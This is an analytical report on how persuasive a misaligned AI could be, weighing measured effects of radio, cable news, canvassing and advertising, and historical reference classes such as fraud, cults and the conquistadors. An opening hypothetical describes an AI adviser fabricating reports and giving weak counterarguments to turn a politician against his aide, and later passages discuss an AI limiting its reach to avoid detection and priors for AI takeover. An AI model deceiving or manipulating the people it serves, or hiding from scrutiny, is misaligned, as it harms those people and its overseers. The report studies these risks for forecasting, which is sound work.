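### Advantages that no human persuader has

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another forum post, argues that an AI is more dangerous as an adviser whom people usually benefit from believing than as a salesman whom they can distrust. According to the post, people picture the salesman when they imagine AI persuasion.

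Its main example is a politician whose AI wants to turn him against a longtime aide. The AI has an excellent record. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, he reads a think-tank report critical of the aide's advice, gets many emails from constituents and hears a worrying remark from his chief of staff. The AI has fabricated or influenced much of this. When he asks it for arguments against the accusation, it gives him the weakest ones available.

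This works partly because he counts one source several times. Suppose he starts with a 1% suspicion of the aide, then sees six reports, each twice as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the reports were independent, they would multiply the odds by 64 and raise his suspicion to 39%. If all six repeat one report, his suspicion should rise only to about 2%.

A human fraudster can also plant false evidence, but an AI could keep up the deception for years without tiring or forgetting what it had told anyone. It could talk to a politician, his staff and his voters at the same time. It could learn from millions of conversations which approaches work on which kinds of people. These lessons would help most with common decisions, such as how to vote or what to buy. Few people decide whether to release a dangerous weapon, so an AI would have little relevant experience to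 learn from, and a failed attempt might alert the target.

The value of tailoring arguments to individuals is less clear. Mercier expects any improvement over human persuaders to come from it, since even a brilliant philosopher can't answer each reader's objections in a book. But he adds that people will find it hard to pass on an argument made just for them. *Levels of superpersuasion* doubts that full personalisation would work much better than sorting people into about a hundred types.

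The politician's AI could mislead him without having unlimited power over his mind. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* accepts that no AI will persuade people that 1 + 1 = 3, but the claim that an aide is disloyal is quite believable. Mercier could accept much of this story, because he thinks people listen to sources that have earned their trust. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone would expose the AI in time. Politicians have always had expert advisers with their own agendas, and rival advisers and journalists often catch them. That protection would be much weaker if the rivals and journalists relied on the same AI. A competing AI could expose the lie, but only if it had the motive and the access.

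Some people also cite the AI-box role-plays, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person into releasing him, reportedly with some success. This is only informal evidence, because he played few games, his opponents had chosen to take part, and he didn't publish the transcripts. *Levels of superpersuasion* adds that his opponents knew they were corresponding with Yudkowsky, not a real superintelligence.

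### A slight advantage at scale

Even if AI never becomes much more persuasive than people, it could do great harm. In the product P × N × e × c, a ceiling on persuasive skill limits only *e*, the effect on each person.

Suppose a canvasser changes the minds of 1% of the people they talk to. At 15 conversations a day for 100 days, the canvasser reaches 1,500 people and changes 15 minds. An equally skilled AI that talked to 50 million people would change 500,000 minds. If it were slightly better and changed 1.2%, it would change another 100,000.

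Scale also weakens the argument from noise. A persuader who wins 52% of contests against equally equipped rivals has little advantage in any single contest, but has about an 89% chance of winning the majority of 1,000 contests and is almost certain to win the majority of 10,000. This holds only if the contests are independent. A recession that turns voters against one party affects every contest at once, so its effect doesn't average out over more conversations.

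Mercier's main reply is that attention is scarce. Another thousand AI-written articles achieve little if nobody reads them, and if AI makes content more engaging, honest journalists can use it too. Competition may then cancel out much of the advantage. This reply is weaker if one side has a much better system, or if the manipulator is an assistant that people already consult every day, since it doesn't have to compete for attention. However, manipulating millions of people also leaves millions of conversations that someone might examine, so an AI might have to limit its reach to stay hidden.

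### Observations that would favour either side

If persuasion has a low ceiling, its effects should level off as AI systems improve. A Bocconi University account of research on single political messages describes an apparent ceiling, with small models already as persuasive as humans. But the researchers hadn't trained the models to persuade, and the account notes that conversation, repetition or tailoring might shift the limit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) acknowledges influential theories that human persuadability has hard psychological limits, yet expects conversational AI to become more persuasive in the near future, mainly through training and prompting rather than larger models. It would therefore be more informative to test whether effects stop growing in long conversations with systems trained to persuade.

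Another test would use factual questions with known answers. Researchers could tell participants that the AI had been assigned a side, then have it argue for the wrong answer. If people behave like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, their average belief should not move away from the truth. If it does move away, and especially if more capable models move it further, the formal limit offers little protection.

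For gatekeepers, the most relevant observation would be whether trained staff, warned in advance, ever give an AI a permission they should refuse. If an AI obtained one after months of ordinary, helpful contact, that would be strong evidence for the trusted-adviser argument. Refusals would be harder to interpret, because under the rule of three even fifty in a row would be compatible with the AI succeeding up to about 6% of the time.

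## Measured effects of past mass persuasion

Theory leaves the upper limit on persuasion uncertain, but researchers have measured the effects of radio demagogues, partisan television, election canvassers and advertisers, mostly by comparing people who received a message with similar people who didn't. A forecaster can use their results as values for *e*, the effect on each person reached. These results range from about zero for most contact by election campaigns to more than a quarter of the persuadable audience for one radio priest, so the forecaster needs to know what accounts for the difference.

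### The persuasion rate

Raw effects are hard to compare, because a message that reaches few people can't move a total by much. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, therefore convert results to a common scale where they can. Their measure, which Stefano DellaVigna had earlier developed with Ethan Kaplan, is the persuasion rate: the share of people who change their behaviour among those who got the message and were not already persuaded. The formula is:

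**f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)**

- *f* is the persuasion rate, in percent.
- *yT* and *yC* are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who do what the message urges.
- *eT* and *eC* are the shares of each group who receive the message. In this formula *e* stands for exposure, not for the effect on each person as in P × N × e × c.
- *y0* is the share who would do it if there were no message at all. Researchers often can't observe this, so they use *yC* instead.

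The first fraction attributes the whole difference in behaviour to the extra people who received the message, and the second excludes people who needed no persuading. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. However, only 10% of the treatment group received it, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The mailing therefore reached and could have changed 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of the group. Since 1% changed their behaviour, the persuasion rate is 50%.

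The rates below come from the same survey.

| Message | Behaviour | Control group | Treatment group | Difference in exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 44.8% | 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| One to three mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 42.2% | 42.8% | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Phone calls by a youth group, four US cities, 2000 | Voting | 66.0% | 71.1% | 73.7% | 20.5% |
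| Door-to-door fundraising, North Carolina, 2004 | Donating | 0% (assumed) | 10.8% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Fox News on local cable, US, 2000 | Republican vote share | 56.0% | 56.4% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Independent TV station NTV, Russia, 1999 | Opposition vote share | 16.8% | 19.0% | 19.9% | 10.2% |
| Free *Washington Post* subscription, Virginia, 2005 | Democratic vote share | 56.0% | 67.2% | 92.0% | 20.0% |

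The raw effects of the last three messages range from 0.4 to 11.2 points, but their persuasion rates differ by only a factor of two. (Vote shares need a slightly adjusted formula, because a message can win votes by changing how people vote or by bringing out those who would have stayed at home.) The 1.0% for mailed cards is a lower bound, since it assumes everyone read them. If only half did, the rate would be about 2%.

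Multiplying a persuasion rate by the share of people still open to persuasion gives the *e* of the chain. In New Haven, 55.2% of the control group didn't vote, so canvassing brought out 0.156 × 0.552, or about 8.6%, of the people it reached.

Some of the high rates for personal contact probably reflect social pressure more than changed minds. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a trial in which 10.9% of households that opened the door gave money to an out-of-state charity, although people consistently ranked that charity last out of five. Giving a stranger a few dollars is a much smaller step than changing one's vote, but the result shows that a persuader can get people to act without convincing them.

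### Broadcasts that reached some places by accident

People choose what they listen to, so comparing a station's audience with everyone else mostly shows who already agreed with it. Natural experiments avoid this problem by using accidental variation, such as radio reception blocked by hills, in place of random assignment.

Father Charles Coughlin was a Catholic priest whose populist radio programme drew 30 million weekly listeners in the United States in the 1930s. He supported President Franklin D. Roosevelt in 1933 but had turned fiercely against him by 1936. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimates how much his broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's vote share in that year's election. Terrain happened to weaken Coughlin's signal in some counties more than in others. Wang compared counties by the signal they actually received, holding constant the signal he calculated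 each would have received over open ground.

Across 1,978 counties outside the South, a signal one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between counties) lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points. The effect was 1.5 to 2.1 points when Wang compared only neighbouring counties with similar open-ground signals. The stronger signal also raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 points, and Wang estimates that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote without Coughlin. So for every 100 voters, the stronger signal added about 12 listeners, of whom 8.6 would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. Of those 8.6, 2.4 turned against him, which gives a persuasion rate of 2.4/8.6, or about 28%. The standard error is 8.9 points, so the data are compatible with rates from about 11% to 46%.

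The listening figures are also weak because they come from a 1938 poll that asked people to recall whether they had listened before the 1936 election, and that recorded only the state where each person lived. The estimate that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% without Coughlin is doubtful too, because it extrapolates to a country in which every county had the weakest signal in the sample. Roosevelt actually won 58.4% in these counties, so the estimate implies that Coughlin reduced his share by 12 points. Yet about 30% of people in the poll had listened regularly, and if 28% of the Roosevelt supporters among them defected, the loss would be only 6 points. Occasional listeners and word of mouth might explain part of the gap. The persuasion rate is less sensitive to this problem, and would rise only to about 31% if Roosevelt's true share without Coughlin was 64%.

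*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with and without access to radio, treating access as close to random after accounting for other differences. Support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio after the Weimar government introduced pro-government political news. The Nazis seized control of the radio in 1933, and one month of their propaganda completely undid this effect. Wang's comparison of earlier studies lists a persuasion rate of 36.8% for the pro-Weimar broadcasts in 1930 and 8.9% for the Nazi broadcasts before the election of March 1933. The broadcasts with the higher rate supported the side that lost, so a high persuasion rate doesn't guarantee a political result.

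The effect of Nazi radio also varied from place to place. Adena and colleagues find that anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and had the opposite effect where it had been weak. A forecaster who knew only the average effect could miss serious harm in the places most receptive to the message.

Fox News is a more recent case, from a democracy with many competing news sources. The conservative channel launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 about 20% of US towns had it on cable. Local cable companies could carry only a limited number of channels, and those in neighbouring towns often chose differently. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2006) compared voting in 9,256 towns across 28 states. Before the channel existed, the towns that later got it had voted much like the others. By 2000, the Republican share of the presidential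 vote had risen 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News shifted about 200,000 votes to the Republicans nationally in the 2000 presidential election. That was small compared with the 3.5-point swing to the Republicans in their sample since 1996, but they think it probably decided the election because the result was extremely close. The same persuasive effect might not have changed the outcome in 1996.

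Estimates of how persuasive Fox News was depend on how many people are assumed to have watched it because it was available in their town. DellaVigna and Kaplan's main audience data imply that it convinced 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, but other audience measures imply up to 30%. If the channel reached an extra 3.7% of residents, as in the table, a 0.4-point effect means that it persuaded about one in nine of them. If it reached an extra 10%, the same effect means that it persuaded only one in 25. A later study by Martin and Yurukoglu, included in Wang's comparison, puts the rate in 2000 at 58%. Even with excellent voting records, estimates for a single channel in a single election differ by a factor of nearly 20.

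The Fox News study is also relevant to the last section's rational judge, whom a persuader can't systematically mislead. DellaVigna and Kaplan show that rational viewers could be swayed at first, because they wouldn't know whether favourable coverage of a candidate reflected his merits or the channel's slant. As they learned the slant, they would discount it, and the effect would fade. But the effect seemed to last, and may have grown between 2000 and 2004. This suggests that viewers didn't discount the slant enough, although four years may have been too short for them to learn it.

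### Hate radio in Rwanda

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called on the Hutu majority to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Between 500,000 and a million people died. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) attributes the participation of about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to the station.

The Rwandan radio station RTLM had one transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a weaker one in the capital. Rwanda is so hilly that a village could lose the signal because a hilltop happened to be in the way. Yanagizawa-Drott used terrain maps to predict reception in 1,065 villages. He then compared villages in the same commune (a local administrative district), allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted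 for it. Full reception raised that number by 62% to 69% compared with no reception. The national effect was much smaller because most villages had poor reception or none.

Reception of Radio Rwanda, a government station with much less extreme content, had no measurable effect. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to radio access itself rather than to what RTLM broadcast.

Yanagizawa-Drott also found that RTLM affected villages that couldn't receive it. Militia violence was higher where more people within 10 kilometres had reception. He estimates that these spillovers added about 16,000 militia participants, compared with 6,000 from reception in the participants' own villages. He found no such spillovers for violence by people outside the militias.

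Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that radio reception doesn't show that people listened. Nobody has data on who listened to RTLM, so nobody can calculate its persuasion rate. In the German case, Adena and colleagues used radio subscriptions to check what signal strength produced more listeners. Danning points out that 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, although only about 20% of the population had predicted reception. In Zambia and Kenya, people carried radios into the fields and listened together in bars and markets. If Rwandans did the same, people in villages with good and bad reception may have heard much the same broadcasts. One militia member reportedly listened from the roof of his shop in the mornings, then climbed down to tell others what he had heard.

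Danning also tested whether RTLM reception helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, then used it to predict which of two other villages had more prosecutions. Over many random splits, the predictions were correct 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% without. He cites other research consistent with this result, including interviews with 210 perpetrators, most of whom said that local people had mobilised them, and an analysis of whole communes that found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing.

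These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 51,000, but they are weaker evidence that the station had no effect. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, both groups in the comparison were exposed, which would normally make the estimate too low. The prediction test could also miss a real effect. A typical difference in reception changes participation by only 12% to 13%, and villages differed in so many other ways that an effect of this size might hardly improve the ranking. Danning accepts that RTLM probably contributed to some killings, since it sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims. He considers the 10% estimate fairly modest and not entirely inconsistent with earlier research.

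Persuasion may not account for all of the effect. RTLM told listeners that the government wouldn't punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that it would treat Hutus who refused to join in as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was credible, because militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. People who joined in out of fear were responding to force, and a persuader without armed men behind it couldn't expect the same result. The political scientist Scott Straus argued, in a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), that the broadcasts mattered only within "a broader context of violence". Comparing villages can't test that claim, because the genocide was under way around all of them.

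### Campaigns and advertisements in randomised trials

Election campaigns seem to persuade people far less than these broadcasters did. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. They conclude that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. The nine new experiments also had an average effect of zero, and they increased the statistical evidence on personal contact, such as canvassing, about tenfold.

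This is consistent with the 15.6% for canvassing in New Haven, because that trial measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for. Getting someone to the polls requires a reminder or a little pressure, while a committed Democrat has to abandon a view they may have held for decades to vote Republican.

HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* reports that Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television and online advertising, but that their best guess for its effect was also zero. They didn't claim that campaigns are useless, since a candidate can still change position, reveal damaging information or influence what the media report.

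Kalla and Broockman also describe an exception, in which the canvassing organisation Working America ran early trials to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. These groups remained persuadable until election day. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this method produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets from polls, past experience and intuition. The average effect can therefore be zero even when some people are quite easy to persuade, which matters if a persuader can run experiments to find them.

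Trials of advertising have also given mixed results. In a campaign for governor of Texas, researchers randomly chose which media markets got television and radio advertisements early and which got them late. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that daily surveys showed strong effects on how favourably voters viewed the candidates. This shows that the advertisements changed what people told pollsters during the campaign, which is much easier than changing how they vote. Commercial advertisers often find smaller effects than they hope for. In the early 1960s, the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising between markets and found that sales rose both where it spent more and where it spent less, so it cut advertising in most markets.

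A result of "no significant effect" may mean that a trial was too small. One experiment on a retailer's advertising covered more than 1.5 million Yahoo users. The group assigned to see the advertisements bought 3% more than the control group, but purchases vary so much from person to person that this difference could have arisen by chance. Only 64% of the assigned group had seen an advertisement, and the researchers found a significant effect when they used a different method that took this into account.

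The same difficulty affects trials on voting. Suppose that voters split evenly and a campaign shifts its candidate's share by half a percentage point, enough to decide the close election described at the start of this report. A simple trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. Ballots are secret, so the researchers would have to ask every participant how they voted. Pooling trials and using information on how people voted before both help. But even if campaigns have a very small average effect, they may still decide some elections.

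### Why the results are so far apart

Part of the contrast comes from what researchers measure. NTV was the only major Russian network that didn't support the government's party in the 1999 election. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give it a persuasion rate of 10.2%, based on votes for the opposition. Wang's comparison gives 65.4%, based on votes for the government's party. The second calculation produces a higher rate because it divides by a smaller group, the people who would otherwise have voted for the government's party, rather than everyone who wouldn't otherwise have voted for the opposition. Neither calculation is wrong, but a forecaster who applied the 65.4% to a whole population would greatly exaggerate the effect.

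Turning people against something may also be easier than winning them over to something new. Coughlin endorsed William Lemke, the candidate of the small Union Party. In a county with an average share of Catholics, a signal one standard deviation stronger lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 2.2 points, but nearly all of that went to the Republican. Lemke gained only 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero.

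Competition also reduces the effect of persuasion. In a general election, voters hear from both sides for months and can see each candidate's party on the ballot, so one more conversation adds little. Most Rwandans, by contrast, had no source of news except radio. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. But persuasion can work without a monopoly or state backing. Coughlin and Fox News had many rivals and no state backing, and NTV opposed the state. State backing probably matters most when the message calls for something that the law would normally punish, as in Rwanda.

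The persuasion rate does not account for the duration of exposure, which differs greatly between studies. Up to four years of cable news counts as one exposure, and so does a few minutes of doorstep canvassing. If the effect of Fox News built up gradually, its persuasion rate for a single evening's viewing would be tiny. Differences in duration make comparisons especially difficult for AI assistants, which people may consult daily for years but which researchers mostly test in single sessions.

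An audience's existing beliefs can strengthen, block or reverse a message's effect. Nazi radio worked best on people who already shared its prejudices, and Coughlin's persuasion rate was about 38% in heavily Catholic counties, compared with 28% overall. The source's reputation also matters. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study in which newspaper endorsements swayed readers only when the paper backed a candidate it wouldn't normally support. Coughlin may have had this advantage because he was a former ally of Roosevelt and many listeners already trusted him. A door-to-door campaign volunteer has neither a surprising message nor a long relationship with the resident.

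Messages from abroad face more obstacles and may have unintended effects. Croatian villages with better reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalist parties, with a persuasion rate of 3% to 4% in Wang's comparison. Strengthening Croatian nationalism was presumably not the Serbian broadcasters' aim. Danning cites a study of Italy in the Second World War that used sunspots' disruption of BBC reception as a natural experiment and found a link between reception and resistance activity. Another study found no association between West German television and protests in East Germany. Backlash complicates an estimate of harm because a campaign that fails to achieve its aim can still make a society more hostile.

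Two differences in method probably widen the gap further. Natural experiments measure the effect on people who chose to tune in when a station became available, whereas canvassers knock on the doors of people who didn't ask to hear from them. Researchers also tend to study famous broadcasters rather than the thousands of obscure ones who persuaded nobody. Kalla and Broockman included routine campaign work, which gives a better idea of what an ordinary attempt achieves. Averaging all these cases would make little sense, but which of them a future AI system would most resemble is a separate problem.

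### Mass messages that work through a few people

Nearly all of this evidence concerns large numbers of people rather than a single official or engineer. The Rwandan spillovers are a partial exception. Yanagizawa-Drott notes that the spillovers are consistent with interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that RTLM persuaded a few key people in the local elite, who then recruited others face to face. If so, the average effect on listeners was a poor guide to the harm, because most of the militia violence the station caused depended on which few people it persuaded.

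Finance offers some evidence on how experts respond to a source with a hidden motive. Some stock analysts work for banks that do business with the companies the analysts assess, and these analysts recommend buying those companies' shares more often than independent analysts do. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study by Malmendier and Shanthikumar that used trade size to distinguish institutions from individual investors. Large traders ignored the conflicted analysts' buy recommendations, while small traders followed them just as they followed those of independent analysts.

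This is encouraging for institutions whose staff know that a persuader has something to gain. But the professional investors knew which banks had a conflict of interest and had seen many such recommendations before. An official who doesn't suspect a trusted AI adviser of having its own motives would be in the position of the small investors.

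## Choosing a reference class for a system unlike its predecessors

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate a new one. Past persuaders had such different effects that a forecaster must decide which of them a manipulative AI would most resemble. It may resemble a fraudster, a cult leader or a royal favourite more than a broadcaster. Choosing the class well greatly improves forecasts in some fields, but those fields have records of closely similar cases, which AI manipulation lacks.

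### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. When the members each wrote down how long the work would take, their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

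Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blame over-optimistic forecasts on the "inside view", which relies on plans and imagined scenarios. The outside view ignores the details of the plan and looks at how similar cases turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a procedure for applying it to construction projects:

1. Find a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
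2. Work out the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

For roads, the class contained 172 completed projects, and 80% of them exceeded their budgets by no more than 32%. A planner willing to accept a 20% risk of overspending should therefore raise a £100 million budget to £132 million. The first recorded use of these figures, in 2004, was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated the cost at about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for surprises and optimism. Reviewers applied the figures for past rail projects and concluded that £357 million would give only an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million an 80% chance.

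The method suits construction because there are many finished projects and each has a measurable outcome. The errors are also stable. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years, so it is reasonable to treat the next project as another draw from the same process. The curriculum expert had much weaker data, and Kahneman later admitted in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's informal survey fell short of scientific standards. But the teams the expert recalled had attempted nearly the same task.

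Flyvbjerg claims that the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them, such as a city's first tram when other cities already have trams. He accepts that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method may fail to predict unprecedented outcomes. Both limits apply to estimating the harm of a manipulative superintelligence.

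### One event, many classes

Any event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of such events often differs from class to class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it affects the main theories of probability, not just the theory that defines probability as a frequency.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if he is treated as a typical spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

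Alfred must have paid, because otherwise the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid would be eleven different people, and only ten people paid. All three frequencies are therefore misleading, and reasoning about how the groups overlap gives the right answer. Real cases are seldom this neat, but the example shows why details of the individual case can matter more than any frequency.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions. If two models disagree about thousands of hospital patients, researchers can check what happened to those patients and correct at least one of the models. This method doesn't work for a single prediction, so forecasters could use it to improve predictions about ordinary AI scams, which happen constantly, but not about the first manipulative superintelligence.

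### Fraud and social engineering

Fraud has the best records of any candidate. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts the total losses at $21 billion, including $17.7 billion from fraud. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion to investment scams, $3 billion to business email compromise (in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment) and $929 million to romance and similar confidence scams.

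The report also had a section on AI for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) puts AI-related losses at almost $893 million across 22,364 complaints. That is about $40,000 per complaint, nearly twice the average for all internet crime. AI may have made these frauds more profitable, or criminals may use it most in investment schemes, which tend to cost victims more anyway.

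Like a fraudster, a manipulative AI would deceive its victims and could adapt to each one. Business email compromise is especially relevant to the manipulation of a few important people, because the criminal needs only one employee to approve something. But most fraudsters want money and move on once they have it, and their harm accumulates through many separate losses. The AI-related total for a whole year is below the $1 billion that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires from a single incident, so fraud statistics are of little help in estimating the size of the worst possible event.

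The figures are incomplete too. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, notes that victims often don't report fraud, and some never realise they were deceived. Most people who hang up on a scammer don't file a complaint either. The figures therefore give a rough lower bound on the harm from successful fraud, but not the share of attempts that succeed.

### Cults and royal favourites

Cult leaders are a closer parallel to an AI companion that someone talks to every day. They build dependence over months and often separate followers from people who might disagree. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited trained scientists, so education is not a complete defence. But cult recruits usually join a community whose members put pressure on one another, and an AI would have to find or simulate such a community.

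Historians and journalists pay most attention to cults that ended in violence. A recruitment rate would have to count everyone who was invited, as well as the many people who attended one meeting and never came back. A list of notorious cults shows that extreme influence is possible, but not how often attempts to gain it succeed.

An adviser who captures a ruler has to win over only one person. Rasputin is one example, and a more recent one is Choi Soon-sil, whose influence over President Park Geun-hye of South Korea led to Park's removal from office in 2017. Like a trusted AI, such advisers have private access and years to earn confidence. Unlike an AI, they can't advise the ruler's rivals and staff at the same time, and people at court can see who spends time with the ruler.

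Selection bias distorts this reference class of advisers who tried to gain control, and nobody knows whether it makes success look too common or too rare overall. Those who failed are mostly forgotten, which raises the apparent success rate, but the most skilful may have escaped notice, which lowers it.

### Small groups that conquered large societies

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 16th century as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and ruled it two years later. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had only a modest advantage in technology, as well as experience in dividing their opponents and winning allies. On this view, an AI would only need to be as cunning,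 relative to its opponents, as the conquistadors were relative to theirs, even if it couldn't persuade just anyone of anything.

Critics reply that epidemics were a major cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's success. The historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* challenges the idea that a few exceptional men were responsible for the conquest. Cortés, for example, fought alongside large numbers of Indigenous allies who had their own reasons to oppose the Aztecs. This weakens the case for individual genius, but an AI could also exploit existing conflicts. The bigger difference from a manipulative AI is that the conquistadors had swords and horses, so their record shows what persuasion achieved when combined with force.

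Kokotajlo considers whether he picked his cases unfairly, and argues that three such successes from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be luck. But two other expeditions from the same region, led to Florida by Pánfilo de Narváez and Hernando de Soto, ended in disaster, although History News Network describes de Soto's as well provisioned and competently led. Adding these two failures to the three successes lowers the success rate from 100% to 60%. Neither figure is a proper estimate, because nobody has counted every expedition.

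Even Cortés nearly failed. When his men fled the Aztec capital on the Night of Sorrows, the Mexica "could have finished off" the Spaniards, according to a historian quoted by Mexico News Daily. With a small change in events, the most famous success would have counted as a failure.

Before reading detailed histories, Kokotajlo recorded what he expected to learn in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He predicted, among other things, that guns would matter less than armour and horses, but gave his exact ranking of technologies only a 20% chance of being right. Writing predictions down makes it harder to reinterpret the evidence afterwards, but it can't correct the original choice of cases. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that gathers historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence, is also limited by its choice of cases. A collection assembled to illustrate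 a danger can show how the danger might arise, but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Earlier communication technologies

Printing, radio, television and the internet each made it cheaper to reach people, and each led to warnings about its effect on society. Civilisation survived them all, but this class is less reassuring than it seems, because people mostly remember a warning as a scare if it turned out to be exaggerated. People now laugh at old fears about novels, for example, but fears about radio propaganda look reasonable after Rwanda. Survival is also a low standard, because a technology can contribute to a war or a genocide without ending civilisation.

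These technologies also carried messages that people had written. A manipulative AI would write its own, adjust them to the listener's replies and possibly pursue its own aims. This reference class is therefore more useful for estimating reach and how quickly societies adapt than for estimating the persuader's skill.

### A set of priors for AI takeover

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff tried to estimate probabilities from historical reference classes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad abilities like a person's. The table gives his estimates of the chance that AGI that surpasses humans would cause human extinction within 50 years.

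| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions | Chance that a threatening invention causes extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
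| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids | Chance of extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The same question therefore has answers that differ by a factor of more than 1,200, even after Freitas-Groff averages within each class. Estimates also vary widely within a class. About half of all megafauna species (the largest animals) died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff divides that by the eight species of great ape, because the other seven caused no known extinctions, and gets 6.25%. Dividing by about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. The data can't show whether AGI would be more like humans or an average primate, so the forecaster has to make that judgment.

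The inventions class has a similar problem. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on a prior and on how many inventions are counted. With the Jeffreys prior, which Freitas-Groff uses, the probability that the next invention causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* inventions that did not. Counting seven broad categories of invention gives about 6%, and counting eighty separate inventions gives about 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. Counting nuclear weapons as several inventions instead of one therefore lowers the estimate without any new evidence.

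Freitas-Groff's overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also estimates the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control, adding governments and corporations as a reference class because they are more capable than any individual. His estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He calls that outcome "takeover", but he explained in the discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that people might still direct what the AI does with those resources, so the figure is not the probability of a coup.

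He describes the work as rough, non-academic and dependent on subjective choices, and asks readers to adjust the results rather than treat them as final. His own estimates are higher than these priors. Some of the summaries contain errors. For example, he gives the AI share of the economy after 50 years as between 34.3% and 69.3%, with an arithmetic mean of 30.5%, but a mean can't be lower than all the values being averaged.

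None of his reference classes is specific to manipulation. To use the results here, a forecaster would also need to know what share of AI catastrophes depends on manipulating people, and no historical record contains that figure.

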